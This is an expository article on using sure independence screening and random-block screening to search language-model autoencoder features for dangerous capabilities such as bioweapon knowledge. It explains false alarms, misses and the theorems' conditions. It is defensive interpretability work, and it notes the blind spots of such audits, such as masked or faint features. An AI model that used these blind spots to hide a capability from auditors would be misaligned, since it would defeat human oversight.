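# Random partitioning and repeated screening as a search for dangerous-capability features in AI models

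## Searching a model's features for signs of a dangerous capability

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and works on them layer by layer. Researchers can break these activations down into features, each a measurable direction or unit in the model's internal activity. In the simplest cases, a feature responds to a single recognisable thing, such as a mention of cats or a bug in computer code. Auditors who want to know whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, can look for features that track it. This is difficult because a single model now has millions of candidate features.

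Statisticians met the same difficulty earlier, for instance in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. One of their solutions is screening, which quickly scores each variable separately and keeps those that score above a threshold. A variant divides the variables into random blocks, screens each block, repeats this with new random divisions, and combines the variables it kept into one list. No published search of a language model's features appears to have used this variant, so anyone judging its promise has to rely on statistical theory and on searches that used other methods.

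### Features and feature sets

In the ideal case, a feature works like a detector that lights up when a particular concept appears, the comparison Google DeepMind uses to introduce its *Gemma Scope* tools to lay readers. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a number and a concept as a quality that a person can describe in words. It calls a feature interpretable only if its value tracks whether one particular concept is present.

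Most of the features in this field come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. The usual reason for using one is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A layer with a few thousand dimensions has room for far more than a few thousand such directions.

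*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard construction and applies it to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder receives the activation vector x at one token (a word or piece of a word). For each feature i, it multiplies x by a list of learned weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The result, fᵢ, is the feature's activation, and the feature "fires" when fᵢ is above zero. The decoder then approximates x as a constant plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_p d_p, where dᵢ is feature i's direction. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, which makes the code sparse.

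The number of features being searched is p. Templeton and colleagues trained three sets of features, and the biggest, with 33,554,432, appears to be the largest single set published. On average, fewer than 300 of its features were active on a token. About 65% were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million live features. OpenAI researchers trained a set of 16 million features on activations from GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*), and OpenAI later searched 2.1 million features for causes of misalignment.

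Recent public releases tend to offer many smaller sets of features rather than one huge one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models with sets of 16,000 to 1 million features. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides sets of 32,000 to 128,000 features for every layer of seven Qwen models. One of those models has 48 layers with 128,000 features each, so a search of the whole model would cover about 6 million features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from three places in each layer of two smaller Qwen models, which further multiplies the number of features to search.

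A feature can also be one of the model's own neurons rather than the output of an autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do. The source of the features hardly matters for a screen, which needs only a column of numbers for each one.

Templeton and colleagues found autoencoder features that respond to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content such as bioweapons. In a February 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic describes trying out autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment.

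### The search as a table

To set up a screen, the auditor collects n prompts and labels each one 1 if it involves the dangerous capability and 0 if it does not. The auditor then runs every prompt through the model and records how strongly each feature responds. A feature has a separate value at every token, so the auditor reduces these to one number per prompt, commonly the largest value. The result is a table with n rows, p feature columns and one label column.

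Here is an invented case with six prompts and four features.

| Prompt asks about | A: laboratory biology | B: British spelling | C: evading official checks | D: quantities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| making a virus spread more easily | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| getting round a DNA-order check | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| producing a toxin in bulk | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| how vaccine trials work | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
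| baking bread | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a court ruling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Marginal correlation** | **0.79** | **0.82** | **0.45** | **0.00** | |

The marginal correlation in the bottom row is the ordinary correlation between one feature and the label, ignoring all other features. Column C has a mean of 1, so its deviations from the mean are 5 once and −1 five times, and their squares sum to 30. The label's deviations are ±0.5, and their squares sum to 1.5. Multiplying the two sets of deviations row by row and adding the products gives 3, so the correlation is 3/√(30 × 1.5) ≈ 0.45.

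Suppose that A and C are important in the statistical sense, meaning that they have nonzero coefficients when the label is predicted from all features together. A threshold of 0.5 keeps A and B. Feature B is a false alarm (an unimportant feature that the screen keeps), because the three dangerous prompts happened to contain more British spelling. Feature C is a miss (an important feature that the screen drops), because it fired on only one of the dangerous prompts. With the threshold lowered to 0.4, the screen keeps C but also still keeps B.

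With six rows and four columns, screening is unnecessary because a regression can use all the features at once. This approach no longer works when the number of features, p, exceeds the number of rows, n, because infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the data equally well. Scoring each feature separately avoids this problem and takes little computation, which grows in proportion to n times p.

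*Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2008) developed the theory behind this shortcut. The procedure ranks features by the absolute size of their marginal correlations and keeps the top d, so a feature that is less active on dangerous prompts can rank as high as one that is more active. A procedure is called sure screening if the probability that it keeps every important feature tends to one as the number of examples grows. Fan and Lv proved that correlation ranking has this property under certain conditions, and the result depends heavily on those conditions. Sure screening does not limit false alarms, so the d features kept may include many unimportant ones.

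*Qwen-Scope* used nearly this kind of search to build a toxicity classifier. For each of 13 languages, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, measured how often each feature fired on each kind, and ranked the features in each layer by the difference between the two rates. On 1,000 English texts held back for testing, a rule that flagged a text whenever any of the top few features fired reached an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that were right; 1 is perfect). The difference in firing rates is closely related to the marginal correlation. With equal numbers of toxic and clean texts, halving the difference and dividing by the standard deviation of the feature's firing gives the correlation. The two measures can rank features differently because the raw difference favours features that fire often. A feature that fires on 2% of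 toxic texts and never on clean ones has a difference of only 0.02 but a correlation of 0.10.

### What chance alone produces

Feature B in the toy table got the highest score by accident, and such accidents become more common as the number of features, p, grows. Fan and Lv simulated this with independent random variables, so any correlation between them was accidental. They recorded the largest correlation between any two variables in a sample of n = 60, and did this 500 times with p = 1,000 and 500 times with p = 5,000. The largest correlation was substantial in both cases and tended to be higher with 5,000 variables. The typical maximum, calculated for their set-up, is about 0.58 for p = 1,000 and 0.63 for p = 5,000.

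Their simulation compares every variable with every other, which is nearly half a million pairs when p is 1,000. A screen compares each feature with only one label, so there are fewer opportunities for a large correlation to arise by chance, but still many. The next table gives the calculated median of the largest absolute correlation between a label and p unrelated features, assuming the features are independent and have bell-shaped distributions.

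| Unrelated features (p) | n = 60 | n = 1,000 | n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 12,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

With 60 prompts and a feature set the size of Anthropic's, a correlation of 0.6 is therefore no evidence that a feature is related to the capability. Extra examples help a good deal, because the largest correlation expected by chance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, n, and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, p. Four thousand examples are easy to find for toxic language but much harder to find for a narrow and dangerous skill, where experts may have to write and label each prompt.

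Real features are zero most of the time rather than following a bell curve, and this produces particularly convincing coincidences. Suppose 30 of 60 prompts are dangerous, and a million unrelated features each fire on exactly six prompts. The probability that all six are dangerous is about 1.2%, so around 12,000 features would fire only on dangerous prompts. A person who read the examples for one of these features could easily believe that it detects danger.

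### Three questions

An auditor may want a screen to establish any of three things, and the evidence needed is different for each.

An auditor can test whether the table as a whole contains any signal without identifying which features carry it. The auditor trains a classifier on part of the data and checks whether it beats chance on the rest. This test doesn't require a feature set, because the classifier can be trained directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation in which Kantamneni and colleagues ran 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than those built on activations.

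A feature set is more useful for finding which features carry the signal. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders work well for discovering which concepts predict an outcome, but poorly for acting on a concept the user already knows. A capability screen is mostly a discovery task, since the auditor supplies the label and wants to learn which features go with it. But a high score does not show that a feature is part of the capability. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) class a correlation on the data used for the search as weak evidence even for prediction, and ask for held-out data and checks for confounding. Feature A also fired on the vaccine question, so it may track only the subject of biology. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn about their deception features that knowing about lies,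 being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations to see whether behaviour changes, comes closer to establishing cause. He and colleagues picked out candidate refusal features from one constructed exchange and found that steering with selected features could push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests.

Sure screening cannot settle whether an empty result shows absence, because it covers only important features that are columns in the table. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several reasons why a search may fail: the wrong choice of activations, the constraints on the autoencoder, gaps in its training data, or errors in the encoding step. They add that an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent, because a more specialised feature can activate in place of a broader one on some inputs. Michaud, Gorton and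 McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a model in which autoencoders learn common features first, so they would learn rare ones last or not at all. Templeton and colleagues' feature sets accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and a screen cannot detect information in the remainder, however many examples the auditor collects.

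### The cost of a miss

Most statistical practice guards against false alarms. A researcher who tests a new drug usually accepts a 5% risk of declaring a useless drug effective, and tightens the standard when making many comparisons. This suits science because a published false finding can mislead people for years, while researchers will often get another chance to find an effect they missed.

In a safety check, dropping an important feature is worse than keeping an unimportant one. Someone can examine and discard an unimportant feature, which only takes time. But if the screen drops the one feature that mattered, no later step will recover it, and the auditor may approve a model that has the dangerous capability.

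Suppose an auditor has 4,000 examples, a million unrelated features and one important feature whose true correlation with the label is 0.07. To keep the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%, the auditor must set the correlation threshold near 0.086, and will then miss the important feature about 85% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 cuts the risk of a miss to about 3%, but roughly 11,400 unrelated features also pass.

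Reading a list of 11,400 features would take a person about 950 hours at five minutes each. Language models can now do much of the first reading by comparing texts on which a feature fires strongly with texts on which it does not, and proposing a description. But the auditor cannot tell from a description whether the feature's link with the label was luck. Checking that requires fresh examples that played no part in the screen. When dangerous prompts are scarce, holding some back for this check leaves fewer for the search, which then misses more relevant features.

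## Sure independence screening and the conditions it needs

Fan and Lv's screen has three steps. The auditor first puts every feature's column on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The auditor then multiplies each column by the label, row by row, and adds up the products. This gives p scores, ω = Xᵀy, where X is the standardised table and y is the column of labels with its mean subtracted. Finally, the auditor sorts the scores by absolute size and keeps the d features with the largest scores. Sorting by marginal correlation would give the same order, because the two measures differ only by a constant factor.

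Fan and Lv suggest setting d to n − 1 or to n/log n, using the natural logarithm. With 60 prompts the second rule keeps 14 features, and with 4,000 prompts it keeps 482. They prefer a list shorter than n because they intend to fit a joint regression to the features that remain. An auditor who doesn't plan to fit one can keep more, and a longer list is more likely to contain every important feature.

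For 4,000 prompts and 12 million live features, the calculation takes np = 48 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds. When the label is yes or no and the two groups are of equal size, the ranking matches that of the two-sample t-statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two group means. Biologists were already using that statistic to select genes.

Screening scores each feature separately, ignoring the others. Fan and Lv justify this by a comparison with ridge regression, which fits all the coefficients together but adds a penalty, of strength λ, on their squared size. As λ approaches zero, ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares, which is extremely noisy when p exceeds n. As λ approaches infinity, the ranking of the coefficients becomes the ranking of Xᵀy, which is the ranking screening uses. Screening is therefore the extreme case that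 reduces noise as far as possible, regardless of the resulting bias. The conditions in Fan and Lv's theorem keep that bias from making screening discard an important feature.

### The four conditions

The theory assumes a linear model, y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β_pX_p + ε, in which most of the coefficients β are zero and ε is random noise. It covers a series of ever larger problems in which, as the number of examples n grows, the number of features may grow too, the important signals may weaken and the features may become more strongly correlated. Two exponents, κ (kappa) and τ (tau), set how fast the signals may weaken and the correlations may strengthen.

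- Condition 1 limits the number of features. The logarithm of p may grow no faster than n^ξ, for some ξ between 0 and 1 − 2κ, so p itself may grow exponentially in a power of n.
- Condition 2 concerns the shape of the data. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The features, once a transformation has removed their correlations, have no preferred direction, and any large set of columns spreads the n examples about equally in every direction. Normally distributed features satisfy this.
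- Condition 3 concerns the signals. The variance of y stays bounded, and every important feature has a coefficient of at least c₂n^(−κ) in absolute size. In addition, the covariance of X_i with y/β_i is at least c₃ in absolute size, where c₂ and c₃ are positive constants.
- Condition 4 limits the correlations. The largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix Σ is at most c₄n^τ.

Condition 3 places two requirements on important features. The first ensures that their coefficients are large enough, and the second ensures that a method that tests one feature at a time can detect them. Together they imply that each important feature has a covariance with the label of at least order n^(−κ). If the important features are uncorrelated with one another, the covariance in the second requirement equals 1, so the requirement holds automatically. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose that a feature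 for routine hospital medicine often fires alongside one for laboratory biology, and that laboratory biology makes a prompt more likely to be dangerous. Suppose also that, among biology prompts, the hospital feature is a sign of harmless intent. The two effects can cancel, leaving the hospital feature uncorrelated with the label even though its coefficient is large.

The eigenvalue in Condition 4 measures how much the features vary together. For standardised features, it is the variance along the direction in which they vary most. If all p features are uncorrelated, it equals 1. If every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, it equals 1 + (p − 1)ρ, which is 500.5 for 1,000 features and ρ = 0.5. The eigenvalue is therefore very large when all the features share a strong common factor, but modest when they form many small, separate clusters.

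### The theorem and why it holds

Theorem 1 applies when 2κ + τ is less than 1. Under the four conditions, if d grows slightly faster than n^(2κ+τ), the probability that the screen keeps every important feature is

1 − O(exp(−C n^(1−2κ)/log n)),

where C is a positive constant. The O(…) term is the chance of missing at least one important feature, and it shrinks almost exponentially in a power of n. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, write the same bound with an explicit factor of p in front of the exponential. In that form it is easier to see why Condition 1 must restrict p: the exponential has to shrink faster than the number of features grows.

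The proof is long, but its central step is a count. An important feature has a covariance with the label of at least order n^(−κ), and its score adds this up over n examples, so the score is at least of order n^(1−κ). The squares of all p scores together add up to at most order n^(1+τ)p. Chance alone contributes about n to each squared score, and correlation among the features can inflate the total by up to n^τ. Dividing the total by the square of the weakest important score gives a limit on how many features can score at least as high as that one:

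n^(1+τ)p / n^(2−2κ) = p / n^(1−2κ−τ).

The screen can therefore discard all but a small fraction of the features without losing an important one. The proof then applies the same count repeatedly to the remaining features until there are fewer than n. For example, with n = 4,000, κ = τ = 0.2 and the unknown constants set to one, the count allows a cut to about 1 in 28. Repeating a more cautious cut to 1 in 20 reduces 12 million features to 600,000, then to 30,000 and then to 1,500. Because a feature's score does not depend on which other features remain, these successive cuts give the same list as a single cut to 1,500.

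Each cut adds a small chance of a miss, so the argument works only for a limited number of cuts. Fan and Lv warn that deleting features one at a time might fail because these small risks add up over an exponentially large number of deletions.

The next table converts the exponents to numbers for n = 4,000, again with all constants set to one. The last two columns give n^(2κ+τ), which the length of the list must exceed.

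| κ | Weakest signal, n^(−κ) | List length, τ = 0 | List length, τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 28 | 330 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 145 | 1,700 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 760 | 9,200 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, 2κ + τ is 1.1, so the list is longer than the number of examples, n. The theorem as stated requires 2κ + τ < 1, but Fan and Lv explain that this restriction is needed only to keep the list shorter than n. An auditor can handle stronger correlations or weaker signals by keeping more features, as long as κ stays below 1/2.

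### Why κ must stay below one half

A correlation measured on n examples fluctuates by about n^(−1/2), even when the true correlation is zero. The weakest important signal is of order n^(−κ), so the ratio of signal to noise is n^(1/2−κ). Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies that ratio by 10 if κ is 0 and by 3.2 if κ is 1/4. If κ is 1/2, the ratio does not change, because the signal weakens as fast as the noise. If κ is above 1/2, the problem gets harder as n grows. Keeping a longer list of features does not help then, because the important feature's score cannot be distinguished from the scores of unrelated features.

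In a real audit the model is fixed, so its features do not weaken as the auditor writes more prompts. The auditor can use the exponent to ask whether the weakest important feature stands out from the noise at the number of examples available. *Aggregated Sure Independence Screening for Variable Selection with Interaction Structures* (2024), which extends screening to features that interact, gives the two growth rates needed for a rough answer. The standardised score of a real signal grows in proportion to √n, while the largest of p chance scores is about a constant times √(2 log p).

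If that constant is one, a feature with true correlation r matches the highest chance score when n is about 2 log p / r². For 12 million features, n is about 360 examples if r is 0.3, about 3,300 if r is 0.1 and about 36,000 if r is 0.03. Going from 12 million to 120 million features increases the number of examples needed by only about 14%, whereas halving r quadruples it.

Scoring features differently does not remove this limit. *A note of feature screening via rank-based coefficient of correlation* (2020) replaces the ordinary correlation with one based on ranks and does not assume a linear model, but its theorem requires every important feature to have a score of at least order n^(−κ), with κ between 0 and 1/2.

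### Yes-or-no labels

The 2008 theorem does not strictly apply to an audit. A label that is always 0 or 1 cannot have normally distributed noise, and an autoencoder feature that is zero on most prompts is far from bell-shaped. In their 2009 review, Fan and Lv say that their original arguments rely heavily on joint normality.

Fan and Song (2010) removed that assumption in *Sure independence screening in generalized linear models with NP-dimensionality*. Their result covers logistic regression, the usual model of how features determine the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fit a separate regression for each feature and rank the features by the size of the fitted coefficient. They prove that this coefficient is zero in the population exactly when the feature has zero covariance with the label. If every important feature has a covariance of at least order n^(−κ), with κ below 1/2, then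 under some further technical conditions the screen keeps them all with probability tending to one. For logistic regression with bounded features, the logarithm of p may grow at any rate slower than n^(1−2κ).

A similar result holds for the two-sample t-statistic, whose setting is even closer to a table of labelled prompts. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, show that the test can pick up all the important features if their signals do not fade too quickly and the sample is not too small. They add that a classifier may still do poorly with the full set, because estimating many weak features can add more noise than signal. An auditor who tunes a screen for the best prediction may therefore discard weak features that should be kept for a hazard check.

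A screen that keeps every feature trivially has the sure screening property, so the length of the list matters as much as the guarantee. Fan and Song bound the length by a multiple of n^(2κ) times the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The eigenvalue appears because the squared true correlations of all the features with the label sum to at most that eigenvalue. This gives an exact limit of (largest eigenvalue)/r² on the number of features with a true correlation of r or more. With r = 0.07 and uncorrelated features, the limit is 204. If the largest eigenvalue is 500, the limit rises to about 102,000, and many of those features could be unimportant but correlated with important ones.

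### What happened in simulations

Fan and Lv first tested the screen on independent features with strong signals. With 200 examples and 1,000 features, 8 of them important, a list of 50 features contained all 8 with high probability. With 800 examples and 20,000 features, 18 of them important, they judged a list of about 500 to be safe. The n/log n rule would have kept only 37 features in the first case and 119 in the second, so even under good conditions, an auditor worried about missing an important feature should treat that rule as a minimum.

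They also ran the screen on real data from 72 leukaemia patients, using 7,129 genes to distinguish two types of the disease. A screen on 38 patients followed by a joint regression selected 16 genes, and a classifier built on them misclassified one of the other 34 patients. This is good evidence that the selected genes predict the type of leukaemia, but it does not show whether the screen dropped other genes that matter, because a set of genes can predict well even when other relevant genes are missing.

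Fan and Lv also tested the screen in three harder simulations. In example I, the response is 5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. Each method kept n − 1 features, and Fan and Lv counted how often these included all three important ones. The table gives the results for the plain screen with 1,000 features, over 200 simulated data sets per cell.

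| Examples (n) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.5% | 25.5% | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% | 86% |
| 70 | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 97% |

Higher correlation between features raises the correlation of both important and unimportant features with the response. Calculated from the set-up, the true correlation of each important feature with the response rises from 0.57 at ρ = 0 to 0.81 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.96 at ρ = 0.9, while that of each of the 997 unimportant features rises from 0 to 0.61 and 0.93. At ρ = 0.9, the gap is so small that sampling error with 50 examples can rank one of the three important features below dozens of unimportant ones.

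Example II violates the visibility requirement in Condition 3. Fan and Lv set ρ to 0.5 and added a fourth important feature, X₄, which has a correlation of √ρ with every other feature and a coefficient of −15√ρ, or about −10.6. The first three features each contribute 5√ρ to X₄'s covariance with the response, and X₄'s own coefficient contributes −15√ρ. The covariance is therefore zero, so the screen cannot detect X₄ even though it has the largest coefficient in the model in absolute value.

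With 1,000 features, the plain screen recovered all four important ones in none of the 200 runs, whether n was 20, 50 or 70. The lasso, a regression that considers all the features together and penalises the total size of their coefficients, also failed in every run. With 100 features and 70 examples, the plain screen succeeded in 74% of runs, but it kept 69 of the 100 features, so X₄ was often kept by chance.

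Example III adds a fifth feature that is uncorrelated with the others and contributes only as much to the response as the noise does. Its correlation with the response is about 0.16. With 1,000 features, the plain screen and the lasso again never found the full set.

Fan and Lv's 2009 review describes the reverse of the hidden-feature problem, in which unimportant features outrank an important one. Suppose that J important features and all the unimportant ones share a common correlation ρ, and that one further important feature, independent of the rest, has a coefficient of ρ. Every unimportant feature then has a correlation with the response J times as large as that of the independent one. With J = 10 and a million features, nearly a million unimportant features would rank above the independent one. That feature does correlate with the response, but an auditor would have to keep almost the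 whole set to retain it.

### Screening the residual

Fan and Lv's remedy is to screen repeatedly, each time looking for features that predict what the chosen ones miss. The first screen cuts the features down to a short list. A penalised regression, such as the lasso or a variant called SCAD that shrinks large coefficients less, then picks a few features from the list. The auditor predicts the label from those few and calculates the residual, the part of the label left over. The auditor then screens all the remaining features again, using the residual in place of the label. The cycle continues until the number of chosen features reaches a set limit below n.

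This fixes both problems in the simulations. Unimportant features that scored well only because they resembled a chosen feature lose much of their score, since the residual is uncorrelated with everything already chosen. Hidden features can also become easier to detect. In example II, suppose the first round picks exactly X₁, X₂ and X₃. The correlation of X₄ with the residual is then about 0.49 in absolute value, up from zero with the original response, compared with about 0.35 for each unimportant feature. In example III, once the first four features are accounted for, the correlation of the faint fifth feature rises from 0.16 to about 0.71.

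The iterated version found every important feature in every run of all three examples, including those with 1,000 features and only 20 examples. These cases were easy in one respect, because they had very little noise. In example II, the four important features account for about 97% of the variance in the response. A handful of features is unlikely to explain so much of the variance in a label such as "this prompt involves a dangerous capability", and when the residual is mostly noise, the second round has much less signal to detect. The first round must also select the features that mask a hidden feature, because the hidden one becomes detectable only after they are in the model.

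Residuals have no obvious definition for yes-or-no labels. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (Fan, Samworth and Wu, 2008) avoids the problem by measuring how much each remaining feature improves the fit when added to those already chosen. Its version of the method also lets the regression drop a feature chosen in an earlier round, which helps when an irrelevant feature is chosen before the relevant one it resembles.

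Fan and Lv left open how far iteration relaxes the conditions of their theorem. Zhang, Jiang and Lan (2018), in *On the sure screening properties of iteratively sure independence screening algorithms*, gave the first proof that the iterated procedure has the sure screening property in linear models. Important features no longer need to be correlated with the label. In exchange, the proof places other demands on the data:

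- The important coefficients must still exceed a minimum size, of order n^(−ξ_β). The inequality that links the exponents in the proof forces ξ_β below 1/6, a much stricter limit than the 1/2 that applies to κ. With 4,000 examples and all constants set to one, 1/6 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.25 and 1/2 to one of about 0.016.
- In every small group of features, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance must lie between two fixed positive numbers. This excludes near-duplicates, because two features with a correlation of 0.99 have a smallest eigenvalue of only 0.01.
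- The procedure must run for enough rounds. If the eigenvalues lie between 0.5 and 2 and the other constants equal one, the formula for the simplest version asks for at least 1,024 rounds, multiplied by a power of n.

The figure of 1,024 comes from a worst-case argument, and the simulations needed far fewer rounds. But the figure shows that the proof describes what happens as n grows without limit, so an auditor cannot use the proof to determine how reliable the procedure is with a few thousand prompts.

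Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the version that can drop features. With high probability, the chosen set contains every important feature in at least one round, but a later round may drop some of them. An auditor can protect against this by saving every feature chosen in any round, though this produces more false alarms.

*Variable Selection in GLM and Cox Models with Second-Generation P-Values* (2021) says that the iterated method often finds the right variables but only partly solves the problems of screening, and still needs the true signals to be sparse and not small. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still gives the failure of marginal rankings on correlated features as a reason to develop other ways of ranking them.

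Fan and Lv also suggest dividing the features into groups of five and screening whole groups, so that the screening can detect the features' joint importance. This is somewhat similar to screening in random blocks, the subject of the next section.

### What an auditor would need to know

By the theorem, the screen will almost certainly keep every important feature if each one is strong enough and visible on its own. An auditor looking for a dangerous capability does not know whether these conditions hold. The capability may depend on one faint feature or on several that mask one another, and the search is partly meant to find this out.

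The auditor can check some of the conditions, knowing n and p, by examining how the features are distributed and estimating how strongly they are correlated. But condition 3 concerns the coefficients of important features that the auditor has not yet found, and the marginal scores cannot show whether it holds. In example II, X₄ and all 996 unimportant features have a true correlation of exactly zero with the response, so even with unlimited data, marginal scores would not distinguish X₄ from them.

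The screen can still support a more limited claim about marginal strength. Suppose an auditor with 4,000 examples keeps the top 482 of 12 million features, and the unimportant features are independent of one another and unrelated to the label. The cut-off is then a correlation of about 0.065. An important feature with a true correlation of 0.1 has about a 99% chance of passing. The chance is about 17% at a correlation of 0.05 and little more than 1% at 0.03. The auditor could therefore report that the screen would probably have kept any single feature with a marginal correlation of 0.1 or more. This claim would not cover a feature like X₄, which has zero marginal correlation even though its coefficient is the largest in the model.

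## Screening in random blocks and pooling the results

In Fan and Lv's method, the auditor must choose how many features to keep, and the iterated version adds a penalised regression with its own settings. *Random Partitioning and Distribution-based Thresholding for Iterative Variable Screening in High Dimensions* (Cheng, Huang and Huang, 2018) replaces these choices with a threshold calculated from the results expected by chance alone. It uses random blocks only when the feature set is very large.

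### A threshold set by chance

Suppose the auditor replaces every feature column with a fake one, made by drawing n values at random, with replacement, from the real column. Each fake has the same distribution as the real feature but no relation to the label. The largest absolute correlation between the label and any of the p fakes varies from draw to draw. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at the value that this maximum exceeds with probability α, and a real feature passes if its absolute correlation with the label is above the threshold.

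With 200 or more examples they skip the fakes and use a formula:

z(n, p, α) = Φ⁻¹(1 − ½[1 − (1 − α)^(1/p)]) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula treats the correlation between the label and an unrelated feature as normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. If all p unrelated features are to stay below the threshold with probability 1 − α, each must do so with probability (1 − α)^(1/p). The factor of ½ splits the remaining probability between large positive and large negative correlations.

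Cheng and colleagues recommend α = 0.5, which gives a set of unrelated features an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. The threshold is then the median of the largest chance correlation. With 200 examples, the threshold is about 0.301 for 34,000 features and 0.333 for 272,000, an increase of only about a tenth for eight times as many features.

### The basic algorithm

For feature sets of moderate size, the algorithm screens all the features against the label and selects every one that passes. It then screens the features against the residual, as in Fan and Lv's iterated method, and repeats this until no new feature passes or the residual is zero. Unlike that method, it has no target number of features and no lasso or SCAD step to remove any, so every feature that passes stays selected.

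Cheng and colleagues tested it on simulated data with ten important features, whose coefficients they drew at random between 0.5 and 1.5. They measured accuracy as the share of these ten that a method finds, so false alarms do not lower the score. One simulation had 200 examples and 34,000 independent features, and the important features explained 91% of the variance. The basic algorithm found 99.8% of the important features and kept a median of 12 features in total. Fan and Lv's iterated method with SCAD found 95% and kept 37. A lasso tuned to keep about 12 features found 89%.

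With 100 examples and 8,700 features, the basic algorithm's accuracy fell to 61%. The choice of α mattered in this harder case. When Cheng and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.8, accuracy rose from 45% to 64% and the median list grew from 4 features to 14.

### What the theorems cover

Cheng and colleagues prove two theorems about the threshold, both for p at most a constant times n^(2−δ), where δ is a small positive number.

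Theorem 1 states that the threshold calculated from fakes shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, if the average sixth power of each feature's standardised values stays bounded across all features. That average is 15 for a normal distribution but about a million for a feature that fires with equal strength on one prompt in a thousand, so it is doubtful that sparse autoencoder features meet this condition. The condition may be stricter than the method needs. In one simulation, the algorithm did almost as well with features that followed a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose sixth moment is infinite, as with normal features.

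A corollary adds the sure screening property for a fixed number of important features. Its proof infers, from there being finitely many important features, that each one's sample correlation with the label eventually exceeds some fixed positive value. This inference fails for X₄ in Fan and Lv's example II, which is important but has zero true correlation with the label. A shrinking threshold gives such a feature no better chance of being selected than an unrelated one. The corollary therefore also needs to assume that each important feature has a nonzero marginal correlation with the label. *A model-free Screening procedure* (2025) avoids this problem by defining the features to be found as those with nonzero covariance with the response.

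The limit on p comes from the method of proof. The proof bounds the error of the normal approximation for each feature at order 1/n², and the p errors together are negligible only if p grows more slowly than n². This limit does not depend on the size of the signals. Fan and Lv allow p to grow exponentially but make stricter assumptions about the features' distribution. The formula z(n, p, α) also tends to zero for much larger p, as long as log p grows more slowly than n.

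By Theorem 2, if the features and the response are normally distributed, the number of false alarms (unimportant features that pass the formula threshold) follows a binomial distribution, which approaches a Poisson distribution with mean −ln(1 − α). For α = 0.5, the mean is 0.69 and the chance of three or more false alarms is about 3%.

The theorem assumes that the unimportant features are unrelated to the response, but the binomial count also requires them to be independent of one another. The proof assumes this independence without justifying it. If the unimportant features come in groups of a hundred near-copies, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but most samples contain no false alarms and a few contain a hundred or more.

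### The two-stage algorithm

When p exceeds n^(2−δ), Cheng and colleagues divide the features into blocks small enough for the theorems to apply. They set δ to 0.03, so with 200 examples a block holds at most about 34,100 features. The algorithm has these steps:

1. Divide the features at random into k blocks of roughly equal size, each within the limit.
2. Screen each block against the label, using the threshold for a set of that size. Put every survivor on this partition's list.
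3. For each block, regress the label on the block's survivors together with the "kernel", a set of features that is empty at the start. Add the survivors from the block with the highest adjusted R² (the share of variance explained, corrected for the number of features) to the kernel.
4. Regress the label on the kernel, and screen all the blocks again using the residual in place of the label. Continue until a pass adds nothing new to the list, the best adjusted R² stops rising, or the list holds more than n features.
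5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for T random partitions, which gives T lists.
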